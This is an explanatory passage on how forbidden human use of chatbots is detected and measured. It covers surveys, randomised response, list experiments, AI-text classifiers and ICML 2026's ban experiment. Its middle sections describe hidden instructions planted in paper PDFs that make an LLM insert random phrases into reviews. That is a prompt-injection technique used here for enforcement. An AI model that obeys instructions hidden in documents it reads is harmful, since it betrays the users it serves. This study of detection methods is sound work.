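Workers may also choose employers partly by their AI rules. Liberty Street Economics reports that Americans whose employers offered AI training said they would need, on average, 24.2 percent more pay to take an identical job without it. People who care that much about AI might well avoid an employer that bans it. But in the Danish data, chatbot use is only weakly linked to moving to a new workplace, so such sorting was probably modest by the end of 2024.

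AI use can also lead to bans. If employers ban chatbots because they have caught staff pasting client files into ChatGPT, a simple comparison of workplaces with and without bans would understate how much the bans had reduced use.

Self-reports can make a ban look more or less effective than it is. Employees who are breaking the ban have a reason to deny it, even in a confidential survey, so some violations may go unreported. But employees who stopped the day the ban began will truthfully say yes if asked whether they have ever used a chatbot for work, and may be counted as violators.

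## How forbidden use is detected and what each method misses

Investigators can detect forbidden AI use by surveying people or by looking for documents, purchases, log entries or signs of AI in a finished text. Each method works only if the use left the kind of trace it relies on.

### Documents, purchases and leaks

A public-records request asks a public body for documents that fit a description, such as all emails between two police forces about face searches. The body looks for them, removes what the law lets it withhold and releases the rest. At best, the requester gets dated messages from named officials, which let MacMillan count Austin's requests to Leander. The method misses anything that people never wrote down, or that they wrote outside official systems, as some New Orleans officers did. It also reveals little about private employers, because records laws mostly apply to public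 bodies.

Procurement records, such as contracts and invoices, show what an organisation bought, when and at what price. An expensive system like a city-wide network of live cameras is hard to buy without leaving them. But they miss a free Clearview trial, a free chatbot or an AI feature that a supplier adds to software the organisation already owns. They can also overstate use, since organisations sometimes pay for licences that nobody uses.

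A leak contains whatever an insider was able to copy and chose to hand over. The Clearview data that BuzzFeed News received exposed searches that police managers did not know about. But journalists can't get a leak on demand, or repeat one a year later to see whether a ban has worked. They may also be unable to tell what the source left out.

### Logs and network monitoring

An access log records which account used a tool and when, and often what the user asked for. A complete log counts every use of that tool, whereas emails give only a minimum. It doesn't cover other tools, and it may not show who was using a shared account or why. If a ban forbids only some purposes, the log alone isn't enough to identify breaches.

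*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used logs from 408 people who take part in paid studies on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. All of them used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories and their Prolific records. The Prolific records covered 712,930 submissions. The researchers looked for ChatGPT messages sent while a task was open, then had an AI model judge whether ChatGPT's output had answered part of the task or contributed materially to an answer.

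By this measure, 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1 percent of submissions were affected, and 5 percent of the workers produced 64 percent of those. The measured rate is therefore nearly 70 times higher when counting workers instead of submissions.

Most of this use may have been allowed, because the rules of each study were usually unknown. In 61 of the assisted submissions, the chat contained instructions that prohibited AI. Researchers had made a payment decision on 60 of these and approved them all, so they either missed the breaches or let them pass. The 61 cases can't show how often workers broke such bans, because a ban was visible only when it appeared in the chat.

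The data's main gap was use of other chatbots. About 77 percent of the donors used another AI service more than once a month, and the study did not include those histories. Selecting weekly ChatGPT users probably biased the estimate in the opposite direction.

Employers can collect similar information by monitoring their own networks. Monitoring software records which devices connected to known AI services, when they connected, and how much data they transferred. Unless the employer also inspects the content, it can't tell whether someone sent a client's file or a recipe. Monitoring also misses devices outside the network, and may miss AI features in approved software because their traffic looks like the program's other traffic.

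A website can monitor behaviour on its own pages in more detail. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs while 250 Americans completed a survey about drones. The estimated share who used AI for at least one written answer ranged from under 10 percent on Prolific to over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers could not independently confirm which answers came from AI, or distinguish people who had a chatbot write an answer from people who had it correct their grammar.

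### Asking people about themselves and their peers

An anonymous survey can cover any tool on any device, but only if respondents will admit what they did. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort an answer because of its sensitivity only if they have in mind someone who might judge them, think that person could learn or guess their answer, think that person prefers a certain answer, and expect some harm if they don't give it.

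An employer's own survey about a forbidden chatbot can easily meet all four conditions. A national statistics office's survey, like the Danish one, weakens the second condition if employees trust the office to keep their answers from their boss. A signed declaration gives no such protection. In a study by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of more than 75,000 research papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed using AI writing tools, Times Higher Education reported. Yet 70 percent of journals had clear rules on the matter, and the researchers found that far more papers had probably used the tools.

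Researchers can also ask people about their peers' AI use. *Underreporting of AI use*, by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas, reports that surveys of AI use in the same setting can disagree by up to 40 percentage points. The three researchers asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own use and their peers' use. About 60 percent said they used AI, but their estimate for their peers was 90 percent. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, the two figures should be close if both are accurate, because the respondents belong to the same population as their peers.

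The researchers suspect that shame explains much of the gap. In a second survey, they asked 98 undergraduates about it, and respondents said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone. These answers make shame a plausible explanation, but they are students' guesses about why other students might lie.

Students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, because they see it on laptop screens and hear people talk about it. The Hechinger Report compares this with research on drinking, which shows that students often overestimate how heavily their peers drink.

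The wording of the question is another problem. In The Hechinger Report's account, 90 percent of students believed that "the average student on campus uses AI". If 60 percent of students use it, the average student is a user, and everyone who said so was right. Imas similarly says in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that the questions about peers referred to "a representative friend". On this reading, 90 percent is the share of students who believe a typical student uses AI, not the share who use AI, and the gap between the two figures could exist even if nobody had lied.

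### Randomised response

Randomised response, which S. L. Warner proposed in 1965, hides each person's answer behind a random event. In the version that *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (2019) describes, a device such as a die tells each respondent to answer truthfully, to say yes or to say no. Only the respondent sees the result, so a yes is no longer a confession. The researchers know the odds of each instruction, which lets them calculate the rate for the whole group:

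true share = (share answering yes − chance of a forced yes) ÷ chance of being told to answer truthfully

Suppose 600 employees each roll a die before answering whether they have used a forbidden chatbot. Those who roll a 1 say yes, those who roll a 6 say no, and the rest tell the truth. If 200 people say yes, about 100 of them did so because they rolled a 1. The other 100 came from the roughly 400 people who had to answer truthfully, so the true share of employees who have used the chatbot is about 25 percent.

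The method depends on people following the instructions. An employee who has never touched the chatbot may not want to say yes just because they rolled a 1. If 20 of the 100 people who rolled a 1 said no, the estimate would fall from 25 to 20 percent. The randomness also makes the estimate less precise. With 600 respondents and a true share of 25 percent, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The same approach can measure how often people do something if the die supplies a number instead of a yes or no.

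### The list experiment

A list experiment protects respondents by asking only how many statements on a list are true of them. Suppose an employer randomly splits 1,000 staff into two groups of 500. The first group gets four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work". The second group gets the same four plus "I have used a forbidden chatbot for work". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.0, the extra statement must be true of about 20 percent of the second group, although nobody has said which statements apply to them.

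An employee for whom all five statements are true would still reveal her forbidden AI use by answering "5". In *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, Newton (2025) dealt with this by combining the lowest and highest totals into one answer, "0 or 7", on a list of seven statements. He estimated that 22 percent of the British undergraduates he surveyed had cheated with AI in the 2023/24 academic year.

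The technique can produce a much higher figure than a direct question. In May 2023, Nguyen and Goto (2024, *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*) surveyed 1,386 students at a Vietnamese university, which strictly prohibited cheating and could expel repeat offenders. One group saw four harmless statements and agreed with an average of 1.821. The other group's list also included a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT, and they agreed with an average of 2.058. The difference implies that 23.7 percent had cheated. When the researchers asked the first group directly, 9.6 percent admitted it.

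The size of that gap is very uncertain, because its 95 percent margin of error is about 14 percentage points, as large as the gap itself. The estimates for smaller groups are even less reliable. Nguyen and Goto put the rate at about 33 percent for women in their later years of study, 43 points higher than for women who had recently enrolled. That implies a cheating rate of about minus 10 percent among the newer students, which is impossible.

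Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that the bias from sensitive topics was usually below 10 percentage points. They concluded that at typical sample sizes, list experiments are far less accurate than direct questions, even if they remove the bias completely. A list experiment is therefore worth the loss of precision mainly when both the expected bias and the sample are large.

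Sehgal and colleagues ran such a test on Prolific in July 2026. Of the 504 workers they asked directly, 11.3 percent said they had used AI to help complete a study. A list experiment with 1,996 other workers gave an estimate of 14.2 percent, and the difference could be due to chance. The list estimate had a wider margin of error, even though the experiment had about four times as many respondents.

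Neither figure is close to the 68 percent in the donated histories. About 63 percent of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68 percent of those had used it on a study, the overall rate would be at least 43 percent, three times the list estimate. The donors had averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so they may have had more opportunities to use it than the people in the survey. Some survey respondents may have forgotten a single question they asked a chatbot two years earlier, or not thought of it as help. The figure from the histories could also be too high. The AI model had to judge an average of 39 tasks for each worker whose chats overlapped with at least one task, and a single mistake could count someone who had never used ChatGPT on a study as a user.

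Indirect questions also miss people who don't know that they broke a rule. A survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities, published in *Science* in May 2026, used an indirect method and found that at least 9 percent of AI users had cheated with it. Igor Chirikov, who led the study, told UC Berkeley's Kapoor that the number was conservative, partly because students "still had to recognize when their use was not allowed". The figure also dates from spring 2024, when students used AI less than they do now. Newton let some of his respondents answer that they had used AI but did not know whether it was cheating, which at least separates people who are unsure whether they cheated from people who deny it.

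### Classifiers of AI-written text

A classifier takes a piece of text and returns a score or a label such as "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". It needs no cooperation from the writer and can process thousands of documents overnight. It can detect only AI use that affects the wording, so it would miss a reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a paper and then wrote the review unaided.

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. The share of texts that it flags combines correct and mistaken flags:

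flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives a correction for estimating the true rate:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose AI wrote 500 of a conference's 10,000 reviews, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. It catches 450 of the 500 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 9,500, so it flags 545 reviews, or 5.45 percent. The correction gives (0.0545 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), which is 5 percent. The raw figure was close to the truth because the 50 missed reviews offset about half of the 95 false flags.

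Missed AI reviews and false flags don't cancel out when use is rare. If AI had written only 20 of the 10,000 reviews, the classifier would catch 18 and wrongly flag about 100 others. The flagged share would be 1.18 percent, six times the true rate of 0.2 percent, and about 85 percent of the flagged reviewers would be innocent. The formula can still recover the 0.2 percent, but only if the false positive rate is known very accurately. Using 1.2 percent instead of the true 1 percent would produce a negative estimate.

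Measuring a very low false positive rate requires testing many human-written texts. A classifier that wrongly flags none of 3,000 human texts in a test could still have a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 75 reviews at a conference with 75,000 human-written reviews.

### Rules that allow polishing

The correction also assumes that each text is either human-written or AI-written, which is rarely true of peer review. Many conferences and journals let reviewers use AI to improve the grammar and flow of a review, but not to write its content. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five detectors could enforce such a rule.

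The test started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before modern chatbots existed. For the same papers, AI models wrote new reviews from scratch, expanded the main points of a human review into a full one, or polished a human review without changing its content. Only polishing complies with the rule. The harder part of the test used varied prompts and newer models, including GPT-5.

The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, caught over 95 percent of the fully AI-written reviews. Pangram flagged none of the purely human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1 percent. But they labelled 3.1 and 3.4 percent of the polished reviews "AI", even though both could have labelled them "Mixed". The three free detectors were much less useful. The best of them, Fast-DetectGPT, caught about 70 percent of the fully AI-written reviews and wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of the polished ones.

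Saha and colleagues conclude that no conference can currently enforce a polishing-only rule with these tools. If the tools labeled 3 percent of a conference's reviews "AI", it could be that 3 percent of reviewers had AI write their entire review, or that every reviewer used AI only to polish their own review and nobody broke the rule.

The correction formula can't show which it was, because the false positive rate depends on how people use AI to polish their reviews. Pangram's rate ranged from 0.5 percent when GPT-5 did the polishing to 5.5 percent with a version of Qwen, and conference organizers don't know which models their reviewers used. Carelessly worded requests to polish a review often led the AI to add new content, and Pangram labelled around 20 percent of those reviews as "AI".

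The finding rules out punishing people based only on a detector's label. Organisers could still respond to a label by reading the review more closely or asking the reviewer about it, though an honest reviewer may be unable to prove that the ideas were her own.

A total ban on AI prevents false accusations against people who only polished their reviews with AI, since polishing would also break the rule. Detectors would then have to catch polishing, but Pangram labelled about 75 percent of the polished reviews "Human". GPTZero gave that label to only about 11 percent, though it also flags some reviews written entirely by humans.

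These results affect the best-known estimate of AI use in peer review. Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, announced that AI had fully generated 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. An error rate of 3 percent on carefully polished reviews is too low to explain that figure. However, Pangram also labelled as "AI" more than 90 percent of the reviews that AI had expanded from a person's main points. Most of the 21 percent therefore probably contained much AI-written text, but an unknown share of those reviewers may have read the paper and reached their own judgement.

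Such accuracy figures also go out of date. They describe models from 2025 or earlier, and Saha and colleagues' own classifiers did badly on reviews from models that were not in their training data. Determined users can also lower the chance of detection. Some conferences have therefore tried hiding phrases in the papers for chatbots to repeat, a test that doesn't depend on style.

### The value of finding nothing

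A search that finds no forbidden use is evidence against it only in proportion to the chance that the search would have found it. If there was no use, the search is certain to find nothing, leaving false alarms aside. If there was use, the search finds nothing only when it misses. The likelihood ratio for non-use is therefore 1 ÷ (1 − chance of detection), and

odds of non-use after the search = odds before ÷ (1 − chance of detection)

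Suppose a reporter thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a police force has broken a ban on face searches, and a request for a year of its emails turns up nothing. If the emails had a 60 percent chance of revealing any breach, the probability that the force kept to the ban rises to 71 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance, because officers usually ask for these searches by phone, it rises to just 53 percent. Searching the same emails again would add almost nothing, because it would miss the same calls.

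Investigators can use cases they already know about to help estimate the chance of detection. For example, if half of the police reports in Milwaukee's 16 publicised cases failed to mention facial recognition, a search of similar reports would catch at most about half of such cases.

Detection is also more likely the more a force breaks the ban. If each forbidden search had a 5 percent chance of appearing in the emails, independently of the others, a force that ran 50 in a year would have a 92 percent chance of being found out (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), compared with 5 percent for a force that ran one. Finding none in the emails would then be good evidence that officers were not running searches every week, but almost no evidence that they had never run one.

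## How much bans lower use in experiments and comparisons

In the Danish survey, chatbot use was about half as high under bans as among workers whose employers simply did not promote chatbots, but the survey could not show whether the bans caused the difference. A randomised experiment can show this because it assigns people to work under the ban at random. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran one in early 2026.

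### Two policies for reviewers

ICML received 24,661 papers for its 2026 meeting, and 17,886 reviewers judged them. In 2025 the conference had forbidden reviewers to use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. For 2026 the organisers wrote two policies. The conservative policy "strictly prohibited" LLMs at any stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or write the review.

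The ICML 2026 organisers had first surveyed past reviewers about the use of LLMs in reviews. Of the 74 who answered, about 40 percent strongly preferred a ban and about 30 percent strongly preferred permission (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). The survey also asked how reviewers who preferred permission would behave under a ban. The organisers expected non-compliance to be "non-negligible, but not rampant", but warned readers to take the answers "with a giant grain of salt". They hoped that letting people opt in would improve compliance.

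Among the real reviewers, 16 percent preferred the ban, 34 percent preferred permission and 50 percent accepted either. Authors could require the ban for their own paper, and did so for 29 percent of papers. The organisers did not assign the ban to any reviewer who had strongly preferred permission.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment inside this system. Reviewers qualified only if they were willing to review under either policy and all their assigned papers had authors who allowed the permissive one. Of the 8,387 reviewers willing to accept either policy, 1,920 qualified. Of these, 1,008 were randomly assigned to the ban and 912 to limited permission. Both groups had given the same answer before the assignment, so any later difference in their AI use, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the policy. The experiment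 compares a total ban with a partial one, since even the permissive group had rules to follow.

Several of the researchers also ran the conference, so they were partly assessing their own rules. They still reported a good deal of rule-breaking under both sets of rules.

### Hidden phrases in the papers

The organisers enforced the ban by hiding instructions in each paper's PDF that a person would not normally see but an LLM would process. The instructions were to include two phrases in the review, which the organisers drew at random for each paper from a dictionary of about 170,000. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form would usually submit both phrases. Somebody then read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instructions and was only mentioning them.

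Choosing the phrase at random protects honest reviewers. A detector that judges style can repeatedly flag someone who happens to write like a chatbot. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that when the phrase is random, the chance of a false match has a known upper limit, whatever the reviewer's style. In one of their schemes, the instructions dictate the first five words of the review, drawn from 1,200 possible combinations, so a human reviewer would match them by chance at most once in 1,200 times.

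A false-match rate of about 1 in 1,200 would produce about 44 false matches in the roughly 53,000 reviews written under ICML's ban. With two phrases from the larger dictionary, the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

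The test is much less reliable at catching chatbot use. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80 percent of the time, but that figure applies only when a reviewer gives the file to a chatbot and keeps its wording. The test misses reviewers who paste in their own notes for polishing, ask the chatbot to explain a proof, or rewrite its answer. Reviewers could also look for the instructions, because the method was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that the test might catch only "the most egregious and careless" uses.

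The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1.5 percent of the reviews written under the ban. The organisers deleted those reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own papers, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2 percent of all submissions. They also removed 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged.

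The same test flagged about 2.9 percent of roughly 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy, and nobody was punished for them. That is about twice the rate under the ban, but some of the difference may come from who was in each group. Chance decided the policy for only 1,920 reviewers, and everyone who had preferred permission was in the permissive group. Reviewers under the ban also had more reason to edit a chatbot's text before submitting it, so some of the difference may be better concealment. A flag under the permissive policy doesn't prove a breach, because the policy let reviewers upload the paper and then ask for help with polishing in the same chat.

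NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, adopted hidden instructions later in 2026, and reviewers soon found them. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, saw them after converting a PDF into a Word document. He at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted them. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same instructions in all four papers assigned to her. If NeurIPS used the same phrases in every paper, it lost the protection of choosing them at random, especially with wording as ordinary as "The claims of the paper".

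### Three readings of the same ban

Kim and colleagues also surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026 and ran some of the reviews through Pangram, a commercial classifier of AI-written text. The three methods gave very different results.

| Method | Under the ban | Under limited permission | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | 1.5% flagged | 2.9% flagged | Reviews containing both planted phrases |
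| Anonymous survey | 22.5% | 91.5% | Reviewers who said they had used an LLM at any point |
| Classifier, randomised groups only | 48.2% human-written | 35.4% human-written | Reviews that Pangram did not label as AI-generated or mixed |

The first two rows differ partly because one counts reviews and the other counts reviewers. About 11,000 people reviewed under the ban, and the hidden phrases caught 506 of them, or between 4 and 5 percent. The survey left out anyone the conference had caught. Counting all 506 as users would raise the survey's 22.5 percent to about 26 percent, or some 2,900 people. On those figures, the hidden phrases caught roughly one in six of the reviewers who broke the ban.

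Most of the remaining gap exists because the methods detect different kinds of use. The survey asked about any use during the review process. Among respondents under either policy who had used an LLM, 74 percent had polished their own text with it and 67 percent had used it to understand the paper. Neither use would necessarily put a planted phrase into a review.

Only about 7 percent of reviewers answered the survey, and winners of the conference's top reviewing award were overrepresented, making up 41 percent of respondents compared with 25 percent of all reviewers. Kim and colleagues adjusted for this, and the figure for the ban changed only slightly, to 23.3 percent. But they could not adjust for rule-breakers who chose not to answer. About 10 percent of respondents said they were unsure which policy they had been under, and some of them may have known but been reluctant to say.

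The 69-point gap in the survey does not measure the ban's effect, because the groups include everyone who chose their own policy. Reviewers under the ban also had to confess to a breach if they reported using AI, while those in the other group were usually describing permitted behaviour. Even among reviewers who were allowed to use AI, 36.5 percent reported doing something their policy expressly disallowed. Some said they had been overwhelmed by the number of papers or unsure what the policy allowed.

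The Pangram classifier put 51.8 percent of the reviews from the randomised ban group in its AI-generated or mixed categories, more than twice the share of surveyed reviewers who admitted any use under the ban. Under-reporting could explain some of the gap. So could the make-up of the groups, because the survey included people who had asked for the ban and the randomised group did not.

But not every such review was a breach. A grammar checker that rewrites sentences might leave enough AI wording for a review to be labeled "mixed", and the ban exempted inadvertent use of such tools. Pangram also errs in the other direction, since Saha and colleagues found that it labels most polished reviews as human-written. The non-compliance rate was therefore probably above 22.5 percent, but the classifier can't show by how much.

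### Separating effect from selection

The classifier's figures are more useful for comparing the randomised groups than for estimating how many reviewers broke the rules. If Pangram makes the same mistakes in both groups, many of them cancel out. It rated 48.2 percent of reviews human-written under the ban and 35.4 percent under limited permission, a difference of 12.8 percentage points. With 500 reviews from each group, the margin of error for that difference is about 6 points.

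Under limited permission, 64.6 percent of reviews showed signs of AI, compared with 51.8 percent under the ban. Replacing a partial ban with a total one therefore reduced AI-marked reviews by 12.8 points, or about a fifth. This is the best available estimate of the ICML ban's effect, but it covers only AI use that shows in the wording. The ban may have had a larger effect on uses that Pangram cannot detect, such as asking a chatbot to explain a paper. Or its effect may have been smaller than 12.8 points, if reviewers under the ban took more trouble to disguise chatbot text.

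People who chose their policy differed far more. Pangram rated 59.0 percent of reviews as human-written among reviewers who had preferred the ban and 29.0 percent among those who had preferred permission. The experiment suggests that more than half of this 30-point gap, about 17 points, is a selection effect, because people who asked for a ban were already less inclined to use AI. Crediting the ban with the whole gap would therefore overstate its effect.

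The reviewers who would accept either policy make it possible to break the gap down another way:

- Among reviewers under the ban, those who had preferred it had 59.0 percent human-written reviews, and those who had accepted either policy had 47.4 percent. That is a gap of 11.6 points between people under the same rule.
- Among reviewers who had accepted either policy, the share was 47.4 percent under the ban and 37.0 percent under permission, a gap of 10.4 points between people with the same stated preference.
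- Among reviewers under permission, those who had accepted either policy had 37.0 percent and those who had preferred permission had 29.0 percent, a gap of 8 points.

The three gaps add up to 30 points, but only the middle one reflects the difference in policy. That gap is close to the 12.8 points from the randomised groups, which is reassuring.

These subtractions are rough, and the split between effect and selection could easily be off by several points. The figures by preference come from a separate sample of 800 reviews, which Kim and colleagues reweighted to represent the whole conference. That sample had only about 100 reviews by people who had preferred permission, so their true share could plausibly be from 20 to 38 percent. The groups also reviewed different papers, and most of the people who accepted either policy did not qualify for the random draw.

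The experiment also can't show how a ban would affect people who don't want one, because the organisers never tested it on the third of reviewers who preferred permission. Those reviewers might have resented a ban and broken it more often, but they also used AI the most, so there was more use for a ban to prevent. A conference that bans AI for everyone therefore can't assume it will match ICML's figure of a fifth.

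Reviewers' explanations suggest that the rule mattered to many of them. Of those who had not used an LLM and explained why, 62 percent mentioned complying with the policy. Others distrusted the technology or saw no need for it, and would presumably have avoided it under any rule.

The ban had little noticeable effect on the conference's decisions. In a second part of the experiment, Kim and colleagues took the papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and randomly assigned a tenth of them to the ban instead. Those papers received an average score of 3.31 out of 6, compared with 3.32 for the rest, and almost exactly the same share were accepted. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer. Because scores hardly changed when AI use did, organisers can't treat stable scores as evidence that reviewers are obeying a ban.

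### Asking crowd workers not to use AI

Researchers who pay people online to write or answer questions often cannot punish AI use, so they ask participants to avoid it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested such requests in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). In July 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, they randomly divided 720 Prolific workers into nine groups and asked them to summarise medical abstracts. Each group received either no request to avoid AI, an indirect one or a direct one. Each also saw the abstracts either as ordinary text or in one of two formats that made AI harder to use: an image, or a page that blocked copying and pasting.

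A classifier estimated that 27.6 percent of workers used an LLM when they received ordinary text and no request to avoid LLMs. With a direct request not to use one, the estimate was 24.0 percent, but with about 80 people per group, that difference could be due to chance. When workers received both the direct request and the text as an image, the estimate was 15.9 percent. Averaged over all three levels of difficulty, the direct request lowered estimated use from about 24 to 19 percent, which was statistically significant. Asking people to write "in your own words" had almost no effect on estimated use.

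Workers' self-reports changed much more. With ordinary text, 15.8 percent admitted using ChatGPT when nobody had asked them not to, compared with 3.0 percent after a direct request. Admissions fell by about four fifths, while the classifier's estimate fell by about an eighth. The samples are small, but the most likely explanation is that the request made people less willing to admit using it. A researcher relying on self-reports would have concluded that the request greatly reduced use.

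The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Chatbots can read text in images, so users can easily get past the hurdle that lowered use most in 2023. They can still freely ignore a direct request, as they could then.

Xu and Malkin tried a stronger request in their drone survey in the summer of 2025. They told 50 Prolific workers that the research needed the opinions of real people and asked them to agree to finish without AI. They suspected none of these workers of using AI, compared with 4 of the 50 (8 percent) who took the same survey without the request. The difference was not statistically significant. By chance, a group of 50 could contain no AI users even if the underlying rate were 5 or 6 percent, or four users even if the rate were much lower than 8 percent. The groups were too small to show whether the request had no effect or stopped AI use entirely.

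The request had a clearer effect on AI agents, which are programs that operate a web browser for a user. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had agents attempt the surveys. Anthropic's Claude agent completed the survey in 17 of 30 attempts when it contained no request to avoid AI, and in none of 30 when it did. Perplexity's agent completed it 21 times without the request and 7 times with it. If more people use agents for such tasks, a ban's effect may depend partly on how the agents' makers trained them to respond, though users can still switch to an agent that is less likely to follow the ban.

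### Bans and disclosure rules at journals

In late 2023, the American Association for Cancer Research banned reviewers for its ten journals from using generative AI. For *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, two of its staff, Evanko and Di Natale, ran 29,544 sets of reviewer comments from 2021 to 2024 through an AI detector. The detector wrongly flagged only 4 of the 12,908 sets written before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain much of what it flagged in later comments.

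Detections in reviewer comments fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023, after the ban, and then began to rise again. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 sets of comments (4.8 percent), an average of 87 a quarter, which is more than before the ban. The published summary describes the initial drop as more than 50 percent, but the drop was 26 percent by these counts. Counts this small could also differ by 12 through chance alone.

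The figures show that forbidden use, or at least AI-written text, was more common a year after the ban than just before it. The first quarter's results alone would not have shown this. The ban may still have been reducing use, since AI use was growing quickly in these years and there might have been 150 detections a quarter without the ban. No similar group of journals without a ban is available for comparison, and the publisher did not introduce the rule at random.

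A much larger comparison of journals provides evidence about disclosure rules but almost none about bans. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) estimated the amount of AI-written text in 5.2 million papers from 5,114 journals. It grew at about the same rate in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. Only 27 of the journals banned authors from using AI, too few to analyse separately. Nearly all the others with a policy allowed AI if authors disclosed it, so AI use could keep growing without breaking their rules. The study also lacked the dates on which journals had adopted their policies, some of which may have been too recent to affect the papers.

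### ChatGPT in countries without legal access

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, found that scientists in countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT generally used it more than scientists elsewhere. These countries include China, Russia and Iran. Early users needed a phone number and an internet address from a permitted country, and China's government also restricts access.

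Bao and colleagues studied preprints, papers that researchers post online before publication in a journal. To recognise ChatGPT's influence, they had it polish thousands of abstracts from before its release, then trained a classifier on the original and polished versions. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" became more common after polishing. The classifier averaged the probabilities from four standard statistical methods and labelled an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the average was above 50 percent. The researchers then applied it to preprints posted up to March 2024 on bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, and on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science.

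By August 2023 the classifier detected ChatGPT in about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of those from countries with legal access to it. Bao and colleagues also compared preprints from the same month, adjusting for field. They counted a preprint as lacking access only if none of its authors worked in a permitted country. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, its use was 7.9 percentage points higher among preprints without legal access in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher among those on arXiv.

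The result was weaker in the first ten weeks, from 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023, when ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot of its kind. Use in biology and medicine did not differ between countries with and without access. On arXiv, use was 2.1 points lower in countries without access, as expected if the restriction worked, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.091).

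Even that small gap may come from the classifier. Among arXiv preprints from before ChatGPT existed, it wrongly flagged 4.45 percent of those from countries with access and 2.77 percent of those from countries without. That difference of 1.7 points is nearly as large as the gap in the first ten weeks, so the early arXiv figures are poor evidence of whether the restrictions worked at first. The same error strengthens the later result, because the classifier was slightly less likely to wrongly flag preprints from restricted countries.

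A restriction can lower AI use even where use remains higher than elsewhere. Chinese scientists who publish in English have more to gain than American scientists from a program that corrects their English. He and Bu found that AI-written text grew faster in papers from non-English-speaking countries, with the largest increase in China. At the cancer journals, authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI. If Chinese use would have reached 40 percent with unrestricted access, the restrictions prevented nearly half of it, even though the observed 22 percent is still twice the rate elsewhere.

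To address this objection, Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison using only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. In the first ten weeks there was no significant difference, and over the whole period use was again 2.2 points higher in countries without access. This makes it harder to attribute the entire result to English editing. But more than 80 percent of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the test largely compares China with its neighbours. Chinese scientists may differ from Korean or Japanese ones in how well they write English, how strongly their universities reward publication, or how quickly they take up new software.

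The classifier also could not identify who had used ChatGPT or how. A Chinese author might be counted as a user because a foreign editing company had used it on the paper. Scientists in permitted countries might have used it more for coding or reading, which would leave no trace in an abstract. Other chatbots became available during the period, although the gap appeared before Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese alternative, opened to the general public at the end of August 2023.

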